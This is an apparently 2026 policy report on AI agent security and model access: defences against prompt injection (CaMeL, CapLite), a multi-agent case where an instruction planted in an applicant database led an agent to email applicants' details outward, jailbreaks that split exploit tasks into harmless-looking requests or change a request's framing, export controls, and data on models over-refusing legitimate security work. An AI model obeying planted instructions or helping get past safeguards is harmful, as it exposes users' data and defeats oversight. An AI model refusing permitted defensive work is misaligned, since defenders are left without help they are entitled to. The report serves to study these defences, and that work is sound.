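With CaMeL, only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed less than half as many normal tasks as they did without a defence. Small models often write programs that don't run, and one model failed to write a working program in 68% of its attempts. With Progent's permissions, agents completed more tasks than with CaMeL, but more attacks succeeded.

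CapLite uses software to derive security rules from tool descriptions, rather than asking the model to write them. It lets the agent send or change something only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other critical detail. A request to "send this to Priya at her work address" therefore fails, or prompts a question, if the address appears only in the contact list. CapLite doesn't check the text of a message, so a planted instruction could still distort what the agent writes to a legitimate recipient.

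CaMeL also takes longer. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task with CaMeL, compared with 11 seconds without a defence, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The delay may not matter for a report generated overnight, but it would for someone waiting for an answer.

The strongest models gain less from CaMeL in these tests because they already resist most of the attacks. When Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. For a company using these models, gains this small may not outweigh what it loses by using CaMeL, but the benchmark may understate the gains because its attacks are fixed. In large competitions, people who adapted their attacks got past every frontier model they tried. CaMeL's protection of the plan doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack,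 so it is likely to hold up better against new ones.

However, teams of agents can undo this protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent copied the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. In their tests, an extended version of CaMeL that passes data between agents separately from instructions stopped all the attacks, but completed about three percentage points fewer of the maintenance tasks than ordinary CaMeL.

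The design is harder to use for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the planning model has to foresee what might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built this way retained at most 57% of frontier models' performance. An attacker could also exploit a step already in the plan. Many plans include closing any cookie notice, so an advertisement disguised as one could get the agent to click through to a malicious site.

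### The case for restriction

Many companies have not fully implemented controls on their data. In PwC's 2026 survey, 5% of companies had fully implemented all seven of the data-risk measures it asked about, and the average company had implemented three. PwC reports a fall from 7% a year earlier, but its previous edition gave 6%, so the decline may be smaller. In the 2026 survey, 49% of companies had fully implemented data classification policies and 48% had fully implemented data loss prevention, which blocks sensitive data from leaving through the main outgoing channels. A rule such as "no confidential files" depends on complete classification, which about half of companies lack, though a company with partial measures might still protect the particular files its AI uses.

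Many organisations also don't know whether they could stop an AI system in an emergency. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. More than half (56%) didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 38% reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025.

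Kiteworks reports that 63% of organisations can't restrict their AI agents to their intended purpose, 60% can't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, and 55% can't isolate AI systems from the rest of their network. It uses these figures to argue for better controls, which it sells. The figures also support restricting use, because an organisation that can't quickly stop an agent has a good reason not to deploy it until it can.

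Executives may overestimate how well their organisations control AI risk. In a Heimdal survey reported by ITPro, 29% of US executives said AI risk was under control, compared with 7% of the practitioners who deal with it. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%. Heimdal sells security products, so it benefits from such doubts, but a board choosing between a ban and controls should still consult the people who run the controls.

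Permissions also tend to accumulate. Someone connects a chatbot to a database for a good reason, the project ends, and nobody removes the connection. OpenAI notes that an update can let a read-only tool change data, and that two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, one may read customer records and the other send messages. An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs to review, and an eleventh tool adds ten more. A company that approves each tool separately can easily miss a dangerous combination, whereas a rule that no agent may have access to customer records is simple to check.

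Some data and actions are too sensitive for any current AI system. A small rate of successful attacks may be acceptable for an agent that books restaurants, but not for one that can read the names of police informants, because nobody can undo that disclosure. The six national security agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which implies that a company can use AI for those tasks without waiting for a perfect design. But shadow AI also occurs in sensitive sectors. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which looks at critical infrastructure, cites Australian evidence that people routinely share sensitive data with public AI tools and that the risk is higher in regulated sectors. An organisation that holds highly sensitive data therefore can't rely on a written ban alone.

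### When each approach is better

A ban is the better choice when a leak would do lasting harm, the organisation can't limit which data the AI could reach, and the ban is enforceable. A police unit that keeps informants' names on computers without internet access meets these conditions. Staff can't easily paste the files into a chatbot, and the work lost by not using AI matters less than the informants' safety. A temporary ban can also make sense after a breach, while an organisation finds out which agents can reach its data. A complete ban is harder to enforce in an ordinary office where everyone has a phone, and staff there are more likely to respect limits on AI use if they have an approved tool for harmless tasks.

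A narrow restriction works better when the danger comes from particular data or actions. A law firm could forbid staff to put clients' documents into outside chatbots but let them use the same chatbots to research published judgments. A finance department could let an agent prepare payments but not send them. Organisations should enforce such rules with software where they can, for example by blocking uploads of labelled files, because many staff may not know the written policy.

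A company can rely on access controls alone if it knows which data is sensitive, can limit what each AI system opens and sends, has tested that it can stop an agent and cancel its credentials, and gives staff an approved tool they find useful. A company that meets only some of these conditions can start with agents that lack one of the three powers in the email example, and extend their access as it tests each control. ISACA's and PwC's figures suggest that most organisations are at this stage, so for now they need narrow restrictions on their most sensitive data as well as controls on the rest.

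## Should developers and governments restrict who can use the strongest models?

An organisation can limit what its own AI systems can access, but it can't control which models attackers use. Developers can restrict who uses at least the models they host, and governments can order them to do so. Withholding the most dangerous hacking abilities from the public for about six months is reasonable if the defenders who get them first fix software that many other people rely on. The case for excluding people by nationality, as the US government did in June 2026, is much weaker.

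### Forms of restriction

A developer can withhold a model from the public. It can also use staged access, releasing a model or capability first to vetted users and later, perhaps, to everyone. Or it can release the model to everyone and block dangerous requests. A government can order a developer to cut off particular users.

| Form | Example from 2026 | Who decides | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
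| Withholding | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Every organisation it did not invite |
| Staged access | OpenAI's Daybreak programme | OpenAI, after vetting | Defenders who haven't applied or passed |
| General release with cyber safeguards | Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra | The developer's filters and training, request by request | People whose legitimate work looks like an attack |
| Government order | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Foreign nationals in law, every user in practice |

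Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to organisations it had chosen for Project Glasswing. There are no globally agreed rules on who should have access to such models, according to the World Economic Forum's *Anthropic's Mythos moment*, so Anthropic decided for itself whose software would be searched first by defenders.

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, for defensive work. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and went on general release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check requests and outputs for potentially harmful cyber work. When they block a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

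The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin. It limits the damage from jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), because a jailbreak that barely gets past the classifiers will usually unlock something harmless. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that would unlock a whole class of harmful requests.

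OpenAI's Daybreak programme has sorted defenders into two tiers since August, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, expands Daybreak initiative with 2 new tiers*. Daybreak Blue gives vetted defenders the general models without some of the usual blocks, for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for authorised vulnerability research and exploit testing.

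OpenAI used both tiered access and safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen protections. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Daybreak organisations got Astra first when it came out on 3 September, and that ChatGPT's paying customers were due to follow within days. Astra could review code for security but blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Even Daybreak Blue customers had to wait for the most advanced cyber abilities while a small group tested them.

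In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, so OpenAI adds classifiers, monitors use and sets stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk.

The strongest tools are available only to the smallest tier of users. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI introduced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI says the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse them.

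### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It created a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after the order. Officials had told the company that this release would be the order's first test, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

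The government then learned that researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from both models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

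The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains where this power came from. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed the parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but the underlying export law remained. In June 2026 the department applied that law to a running service for the first time. Until then, foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export.

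On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing's international partners kept waiting for Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

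Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose them. Anthropic also announced four commitments:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards.
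- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with other developers towards a voluntary industry standard.

It had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests.

OpenAI went through a quieter version of the same process. At the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal.

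### The government, Anthropic and their users

The administration said that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might misuse the models. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not responded seriously enough to requests to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said the company had never refused to fix anything.

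They also disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Fox Business reports that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic says it exposed only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models, including some from other developers, could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, the model added almost no marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people could already do with other tools. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, while the government gave no specifics in its order.

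Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the directive's standard to every developer would halt all new frontier releases, because no developer can prevent jailbreaks completely. Anthropic does want the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

Customers lost the service even though they had no part in the dispute. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses which had built the models into their work stopped mid-task and usually had no contractual remedy. Willison (2026), a developer, called the news "nuts" in his blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that compliance requires more than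 checking who logs in. If a sales tool sends requests from an employee who is a foreign national to a controlled model in the background, the company may have made an export even though nobody left the country.

Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to limit this danger. An American criminal could have used the same workaround, and some of the foreign nationals the order shut out were Anthropic employees who might have helped to fix it. The government probably chose export law because it was fast and there was no power designed specifically for suspending a model.

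Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. A scale like this could have narrowed the June dispute to questions that both sides could test. But the companies drafting it also sell or host the models, so a government would need a way to check their scores.

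### The case for restriction

Restriction can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can find them. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricting access to a quarantine. Patching is already the bottleneck, so releasing a powerful model to everyone at once could create more urgent repairs than maintainers can handle. If software makers get the model first, they can make some of those repairs before attackers have it. Ee and Kraprayoon proposed a coalition much like Glasswing in 2025. Their broader aim, which they call "differential access", is to widen the gap between what defenders and attackers can do.

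Restriction may also keep some people from becoming capable attackers. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, opposes most such limits but gives the best argument for them. Elite state hackers already have advanced skills, so the larger concern is everyone else. A strong model lets anyone use expertise that takes years to develop, and access limits make the model harder to get, even if they don't stop the most determined attackers.

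Another argument for restricting access is that nobody can undo a release. This is true of open-weight models, because people keep their copies. A developer can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did with two of its models within hours, but attackers keep any exploits the model wrote, and a rival developer may already have trained its own model on the outputs. The argument therefore supports much more caution about publishing a model's weights than about offering the model through a monitored service.

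Glasswing offers some support for restriction, since participating firms disclosed far more flaws, but the number that attackers exploit has not yet fallen. None of the attacks that Anthropic described in 2026 involved Mythos or Fable. The restrictions may have worked, or attackers may not have needed the strongest models. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, supports the second explanation in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), saying that mid-tier models already give attackers a meaningful advantage.

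### Defenders left outside

The clearest example of a restriction hurting a defender is from Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's test agents broke into in July. To work out what had happened, its security team had to give an AI model the attackers' commands and malicious code. Ondrejka (2026) recounts in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that commercial models' safeguards blocked this work because they could not distinguish the defender from the attacker. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Ondrejka acknowledges that his company sells AI software to military commands and would gain from looser access rules.

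A vetted tier such as Daybreak Blue is meant to solve this problem, but it only helps organisations that joined before an attack. A company that discovers an intruder at night can't wait for a developer to check its credentials. Some researchers also think the limits on Daybreak Blue are too tight, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

Large companies can make up for a missing AI tool by hiring more people, but Baloo argues that small firms and public bodies often can't, so restrictions widen an existing gap. Baloo has a commercial interest in open access, as does Aisle, which sells security products, but the cost of a serious search for flaws supports her point. OpenAI's search of the core of Linux reportedly cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential issues, or about $1,270 each. A small charity with the same access rights as Microsoft could not afford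 to use them in the same way.

Ee and Kraprayoon therefore think access to the strongest models will do little on its own for hospitals, water utilities and ports, which also need tools that work with their old equipment and people who can install them. They point to a US health research agency that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals, with test copies of hospital networks so that mistakes don't affect patients. They also want governments to pay engineers to work inside under-resourced organisations.

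Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes a broader argument for open access. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it, so he expects them to gain more than attackers if everyone has the same tools. He also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on hosted models, where the developer can watch and block them. The record so far only partly supports him. A state group and several criminals did much of their work on Anthropic's monitored models, and Anthropic caught them partly because of the monitoring. Saxe does want monitoring and quick responses to abuse, so his position is closer to OpenAI's than his title suggests.

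Restriction also lets developers decide who can use the strongest models, though nobody elected them to do so. OpenAI accepts this concern in principle. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, quotes Baker as saying that the company should not alone decide who gets its tools. OpenAI was then opening its programme to federal, state and local agencies, but it still vetted them itself. Developers can also misjudge the danger. OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the Hugging Face incident showed the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities.

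Outsiders can't easily correct such mistakes, because restricted access makes a developer's claims harder to check. Vetted users also take on a risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* notes that OpenAI can see what they are working on, so anyone who broke into its logs could find flaws that its customers have not yet fixed.

### Countries that depend on American models

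Glasswing's first members were mostly large US firms. Companies elsewhere benefit when Microsoft or Google fixes a product they use, but no member had a particular reason to look for vulnerabilities in, say, the software that runs a Portuguese port.

The June order also raised fears of losing access altogether. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Woodward and Rogoyski, who work at a British university, conclude that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the United States can now revoke access to it within days. A country could lose the best models for defence while its attackers used open-weight models or stolen accounts. They describe this as mainly a future danger, because most successful break-ins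 still exploit basic security failings.

The closest historical parallel to restricting access to the strongest models is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Another parallel is the US restriction of strong encryption exports in the 1990s. The knowledge spread anyway through publications and free software, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Baloo thinks those controls mainly delayed defenders.

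Frontier AI is harder to copy than either parallel suggests. Anyone with a computer could run encryption software, but the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual scale for frontier work in 2026, at $3 billion to $5 billion. They consider training at the frontier out of reach for countries that start with little capability, and recommend cheaper protection:

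| What a country could control | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden loss of a foreign model |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by the global market |
| Staff who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what is available |

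This protection is also vulnerable to political pressure. In July, groups of US technology companies protested in response to reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep their own lawful copies of the models they depend on, along with the computers to run them. An older copy would be good enough for sorting alerts or reviewing code, but it would not match the newest models that attackers might get.

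Access for US allies has improved since the summer. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Poland's response team used the models to help find six flaws in a widely used router's software, and confirmed that the maker's fixes stopped attacks the team had already seen. But access still depends on approval from OpenAI and, since June, from the US government.

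### OpenAI's blueprint and the rules since June

On 21 October OpenAI published a set of policy proposals, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong offensive capabilities become widely available. It asks governments to place security duties on developers of frontier models, companies that host and run models, organisations that build them into products, and users. It also wants governments to pay for better defences and strengthen public institutions, and defenders to get advanced AI while that work is under way.

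The duty on hosting companies would cover some attackers whom developers' own restrictions miss. The developer doesn't vet an attacker who rents an open-weight model from a cloud provider, but the provider could still watch for abuse. The duty would not cover attackers who run the model on their own machines.

OpenAI would benefit if governments adopted the plan, because it sells the tools it wants defenders to have. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. According to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026), the subsidised access lasts six months. A water utility could spend much of that time learning to use the tools, and would then have to pay for them or give them up.

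Governments have been slower to adopt binding rules. The June executive order relies on voluntary cooperation, although Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Congress does not appear to have created the statutory process that Anthropic asked for, and in October OpenAI was still urging governments to enact safety and security requirements. The Commerce Department can therefore issue another order like the one it issued in June, still without publishing criteria.

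### How long a head start is long enough

Defenders benefit from a head start only if they can find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed before attackers have similar tools. Suppose a software maker needs a month to search a large product and takes 90 days, Project Zero's normal deadline, to fix what it finds. The median organisation then takes 43 days to install the patch. The total is 163 days, a little over five months, and about half of organisations would need longer.

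Open-weight models limit how long restricting access can keep defenders ahead of attackers. If open-weight models are four months behind the best closed models, the low end of AISI's estimate, attackers catch up about six weeks before the median organisation has finished. If they are eight months behind, as Ee and Kraprayoon suggest, the median organisation finishes about 80 days before attackers catch up.

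For Mythos Preview, the 163 days from the April announcement ended in mid-September. In late July, Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model on ExploitBench, still could not complete a single exploit on that benchmark. The head start was therefore probably long enough for companies with paid security staff, but it was too short for many volunteers. On 25 October, OpenAI's project for open-source software listed 1,995 findings, and maintainers had accepted 466 patches. Paying people to write and test patches would solve this, but extending the restriction would not, because the head start ends when open-weight models catch up.

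Excluding organisations also does more harm the longer it lasts. A hospital outside the programme is safer once Microsoft has patched Windows, but nobody inside the programme will search the hospital's custom booking system for flaws. Those flaws stay hidden from the people who could fix them until the hospital gets a strong model.

Restricting access for about six months seems justified when a model can build exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected software, or has a similar ability, as long as those with early access maintain widely used products and any serious defender can apply to join. A restriction of a month or two would hold back the excluded defenders without giving software makers enough time to finish fixing flaws. One much longer than eight months would probably outlast the restricted models' lead over open-weight models, and from then on it would mostly affect people who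 obey it.

The June order fails this test. It lasted 18 days, and for the first 14 it also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that could have used it to find and fix flaws. It led to a stronger classifier, but Anthropic could have built one while its vetted partners kept using the model.

Developers could make access restrictions fairer by announcing in advance the conditions for lifting them. For example, Anthropic could promise to widen access to a restricted model once an open-weight model matched it on an agreed set of exploit-building tests. AISI and CAISI already run tests of this kind, so the decision would not have to depend on the developer's own claims.

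## How can efficiency gains be weighed against misuse?

A safeguard on an AI model prevents some harm and blocks some useful work. A simple formula puts both on the same scale:

Net benefit = B(1 − r) − M(1 − s) − C

B is the value of legitimate use, and r is the share of that value lost when the safeguard blocks legitimate requests. M is the loss from misuse that the AI model would add without the safeguard, and s is the share of that loss the safeguard prevents. C is the cost of building and running the safeguard.

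### When a stricter safeguard pays

Making a safeguard stricter usually raises r, s and C together. If they rise by Δr, Δs and ΔC, the net benefit changes by MΔs − BΔr − ΔC. The stricter safeguard is therefore worthwhile when MΔs > BΔr + ΔC, that is, when the extra harm it prevents exceeds the value of the extra work it blocks plus its extra cost. If the extra cost is negligible, the condition becomes Δs/Δr > B/M.

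The table uses invented numbers, with B at $100 million a year and M at $40 million.

| Filter | r | s | C ($ million) | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 60 |
| Light | 2% | 60% | 1 | 81 |
| Medium | 8% | 85% | 2 | 84 |
| Strict | 20% | 95% | 3 | 75 |

Moving from the light filter to the medium one prevents another $10 million of misuse and costs $7 million in blocked work and running costs, so it is worthwhile. The strict filter prevents a further $4 million of misuse but costs another $13 million. It would be better than the medium filter only if M were above $130 million.

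Blocking legitimate requests loses less value when the user still gets an answer. Claude Fable 5, for example, passes blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If blocked requests made up 5% of the value of legitimate use and the weaker model delivered 80% of their value, r would be only 1%.

B also depends on what users would have had otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that the practical alternative to getting Opus about 5% of the time was getting it all the time. If a developer would otherwise withhold a model, releasing it with even a clumsy filter can leave most users better off. But this does little for someone whose work requests are mostly blocked by the filter.

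### Where the formula fails

Rare catastrophes can make up most of M. Suppose the model in the example also creates a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that costs $20 billion. This adds $20 million to M, and the medium filter is still the best. If the chance is 1%, it adds $200 million, and the strict filter becomes the best by $11 million. There is too little history to tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, so the choice of filter depends on a number that is mostly guesswork. Anthropic faced a similar choice in biology, where it accepted many false alarms at Fable 5's launch because misuse could be catastrophic.

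The share of malicious requests a filter catches also doesn't measure the share of harm it prevents. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) note in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that a small fraction of attacks causes much of the total harm. A filter that stops 95% of malicious requests could prevent far less than 95% of the damage if the most skilled attackers get past it.

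Attackers also adapt, so s tends to fall after launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, describes how a contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get past the model's safeguards. The testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions they split the task into small requests that each looked defensive or educational, and in four of those they got an exploit after a weaker model supplied the missing parts. If attackers learned to do this against the medium filter until it prevented only 60% of misuse, users would lose 8% of their value for the same protection that the light filter originally offered with a 2% loss.

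Finally, the formula adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Millions of programmers might each save a few minutes while one hospital loses its patient records. The developer earns money from legitimate use and bears little of the harm to others, which could make it too lenient. It could also be too strict, because an attack traced to its model gets more publicity than a defender who gives up after a refusal.

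Much of the blocked work belongs to people who protect computer systems, because their requests look most like attacks. If they can't get help, their systems stay vulnerable, so a higher r can also raise M, even though the formula treats the two as independent.

### Why dual-use requests are hard to sort

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, asked three frontier models to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, copy the files and delete the access logs. All three models refused the request when it had one introduction and complied when it had another, though the requested actions were identical. Anyone can change an introduction, so a filter that relies on the stated purpose is easy to fool.

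One proposal is to judge a model's response by how much of an attack it would carry out, how much harm that attack could cause, how much expertise it would supply, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Finding security flaws in it contributes a little, and writing exploits for them contributes a lot. Finding other organisations' systems online and running the exploits against them completes most of the attack.

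This handles the two ends of the scale well, but not the middle, where a penetration tester and a criminal may need the same exploit. Anthropic calls such work "high-risk dual use" and says the legitimate cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The text of a request can't establish either.

Developers therefore use rough substitutes. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for flaws but blocks searches of compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source. This rule will sometimes help attackers, who can also get the source code of open-source software, and sometimes block defenders, such as a hospital that has only the compiled version of a program whose maker has gone out of business.

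### Most flagged requests are harmless

Malicious requests are also rare. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of the malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 950 malicious requests and 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of flagged requests are malicious. For half of its flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

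Such a filter can still be worthwhile. It blocks about 105 harmless requests for each malicious one it stops. If each wrongful block wastes $2 of someone's time, the filter saves money overall if stopping a malicious request prevents more than about $210 of damage on average. That seems likely for requests to build exploits for banking software, and unlikely for questions that a search engine would answer.

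A second check can reduce false alarms. In Fable 5.1, a simple detector reads the model's internal activity to screen all traffic, and a separate AI model examines whatever the detector flags as related to cybersecurity. Suppose a second check in the example kept the flag on 95% of the malicious requests and removed it from 95% of the harmless ones. About 900 malicious and 5,000 harmless requests would remain flagged, so roughly one flag in six or seven would be correct, but nearly 50 more malicious requests would get through. The improvement would be smaller if both checks tended to make the same mistakes.

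### How often models refuse legitimate security work

Some refusals are deliberate policy rather than errors. For example, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general version of GPT-6 Astra won't create even a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. A defender may need such an exploit to convince a software maker to fix the flaw. Such a refusal loses legitimate value, so it belongs in r even though the safeguard worked as OpenAI intended.

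The most detailed figures on wrongful refusals come from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts that students wrote at a US competition while defending live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. The rate ranged from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs.

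The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised, rejecting 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. The prompts that mentioned it may have concerned more sensitive tasks, so Campbell and colleagues also rephrased refused prompts to leave out the claim, which brought the rate down to 13.7%. Some of that drop could have come from trying again. There is some reason to distrust claims of authorisation, because attackers make them too. Newer models may accept them too easily. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, accepted claims it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

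Developers publish less specific figures for their 2026 models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is only an upper limit on wrongful ones, though some people have taken it for a false-positive rate. The average also covers all users, and SecurityBrief quotes a practitioner whose team saw legitimate security prompts trigger the safeguards significantly more often, sometimes because they contained routine terms such as "CVE".

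The new classifier that came with Fable 5's return in July sent harmless coding and debugging requests to Opus 4.8 more often, including requests from programmers who weren't doing security work. Anthropic did not give a rate.

Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Anthropic measured this on conversations with its older models that an AI grader had judged purely defensive. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 also refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive topics that Anthropic sent directly to the model, and 0.34% of those sent with the consumer app's standing instructions. But Anthropic ran these refusal tests without the separate classifiers and across 16 policy areas, so the near-zero rates don't mean that a security team can expect few blocks.

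Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect high fallback rates even though the models can help with routine security tasks. Anthropic charges for some blocked biology requests because biology is one of the three areas where its false-positive rates are lowest. It does not charge for cyber requests blocked before the model has started to answer, which implies that wrongful blocks are more common in cybersecurity. The classifiers also check files and web pages that the model reads, so an investigator's request may trigger them if a log contains an attacker's commands.

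A model can get better at refusing harmful requests without wrongly refusing more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones, but this result covers many kinds of harm, so it doesn't show how much Astra improved on security work. Anthropic found the usual trade-off in cyber-related coding tests, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

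### Verification, graded permissions and monitoring

Anyone can claim authorisation in a prompt, but verifying users ties authorisation to their accounts instead. In the base-rate example, suppose verified defenders sent half of the harmless requests that the filter flagged, but only five of the malicious ones. Exempting these defenders from the filter would prevent about 50,000 wrongful blocks and let through at most five more malicious requests. But verifying users' identities doesn't show whether they own the system they want to test, and anyone who steals a verified account also gets its privileges.

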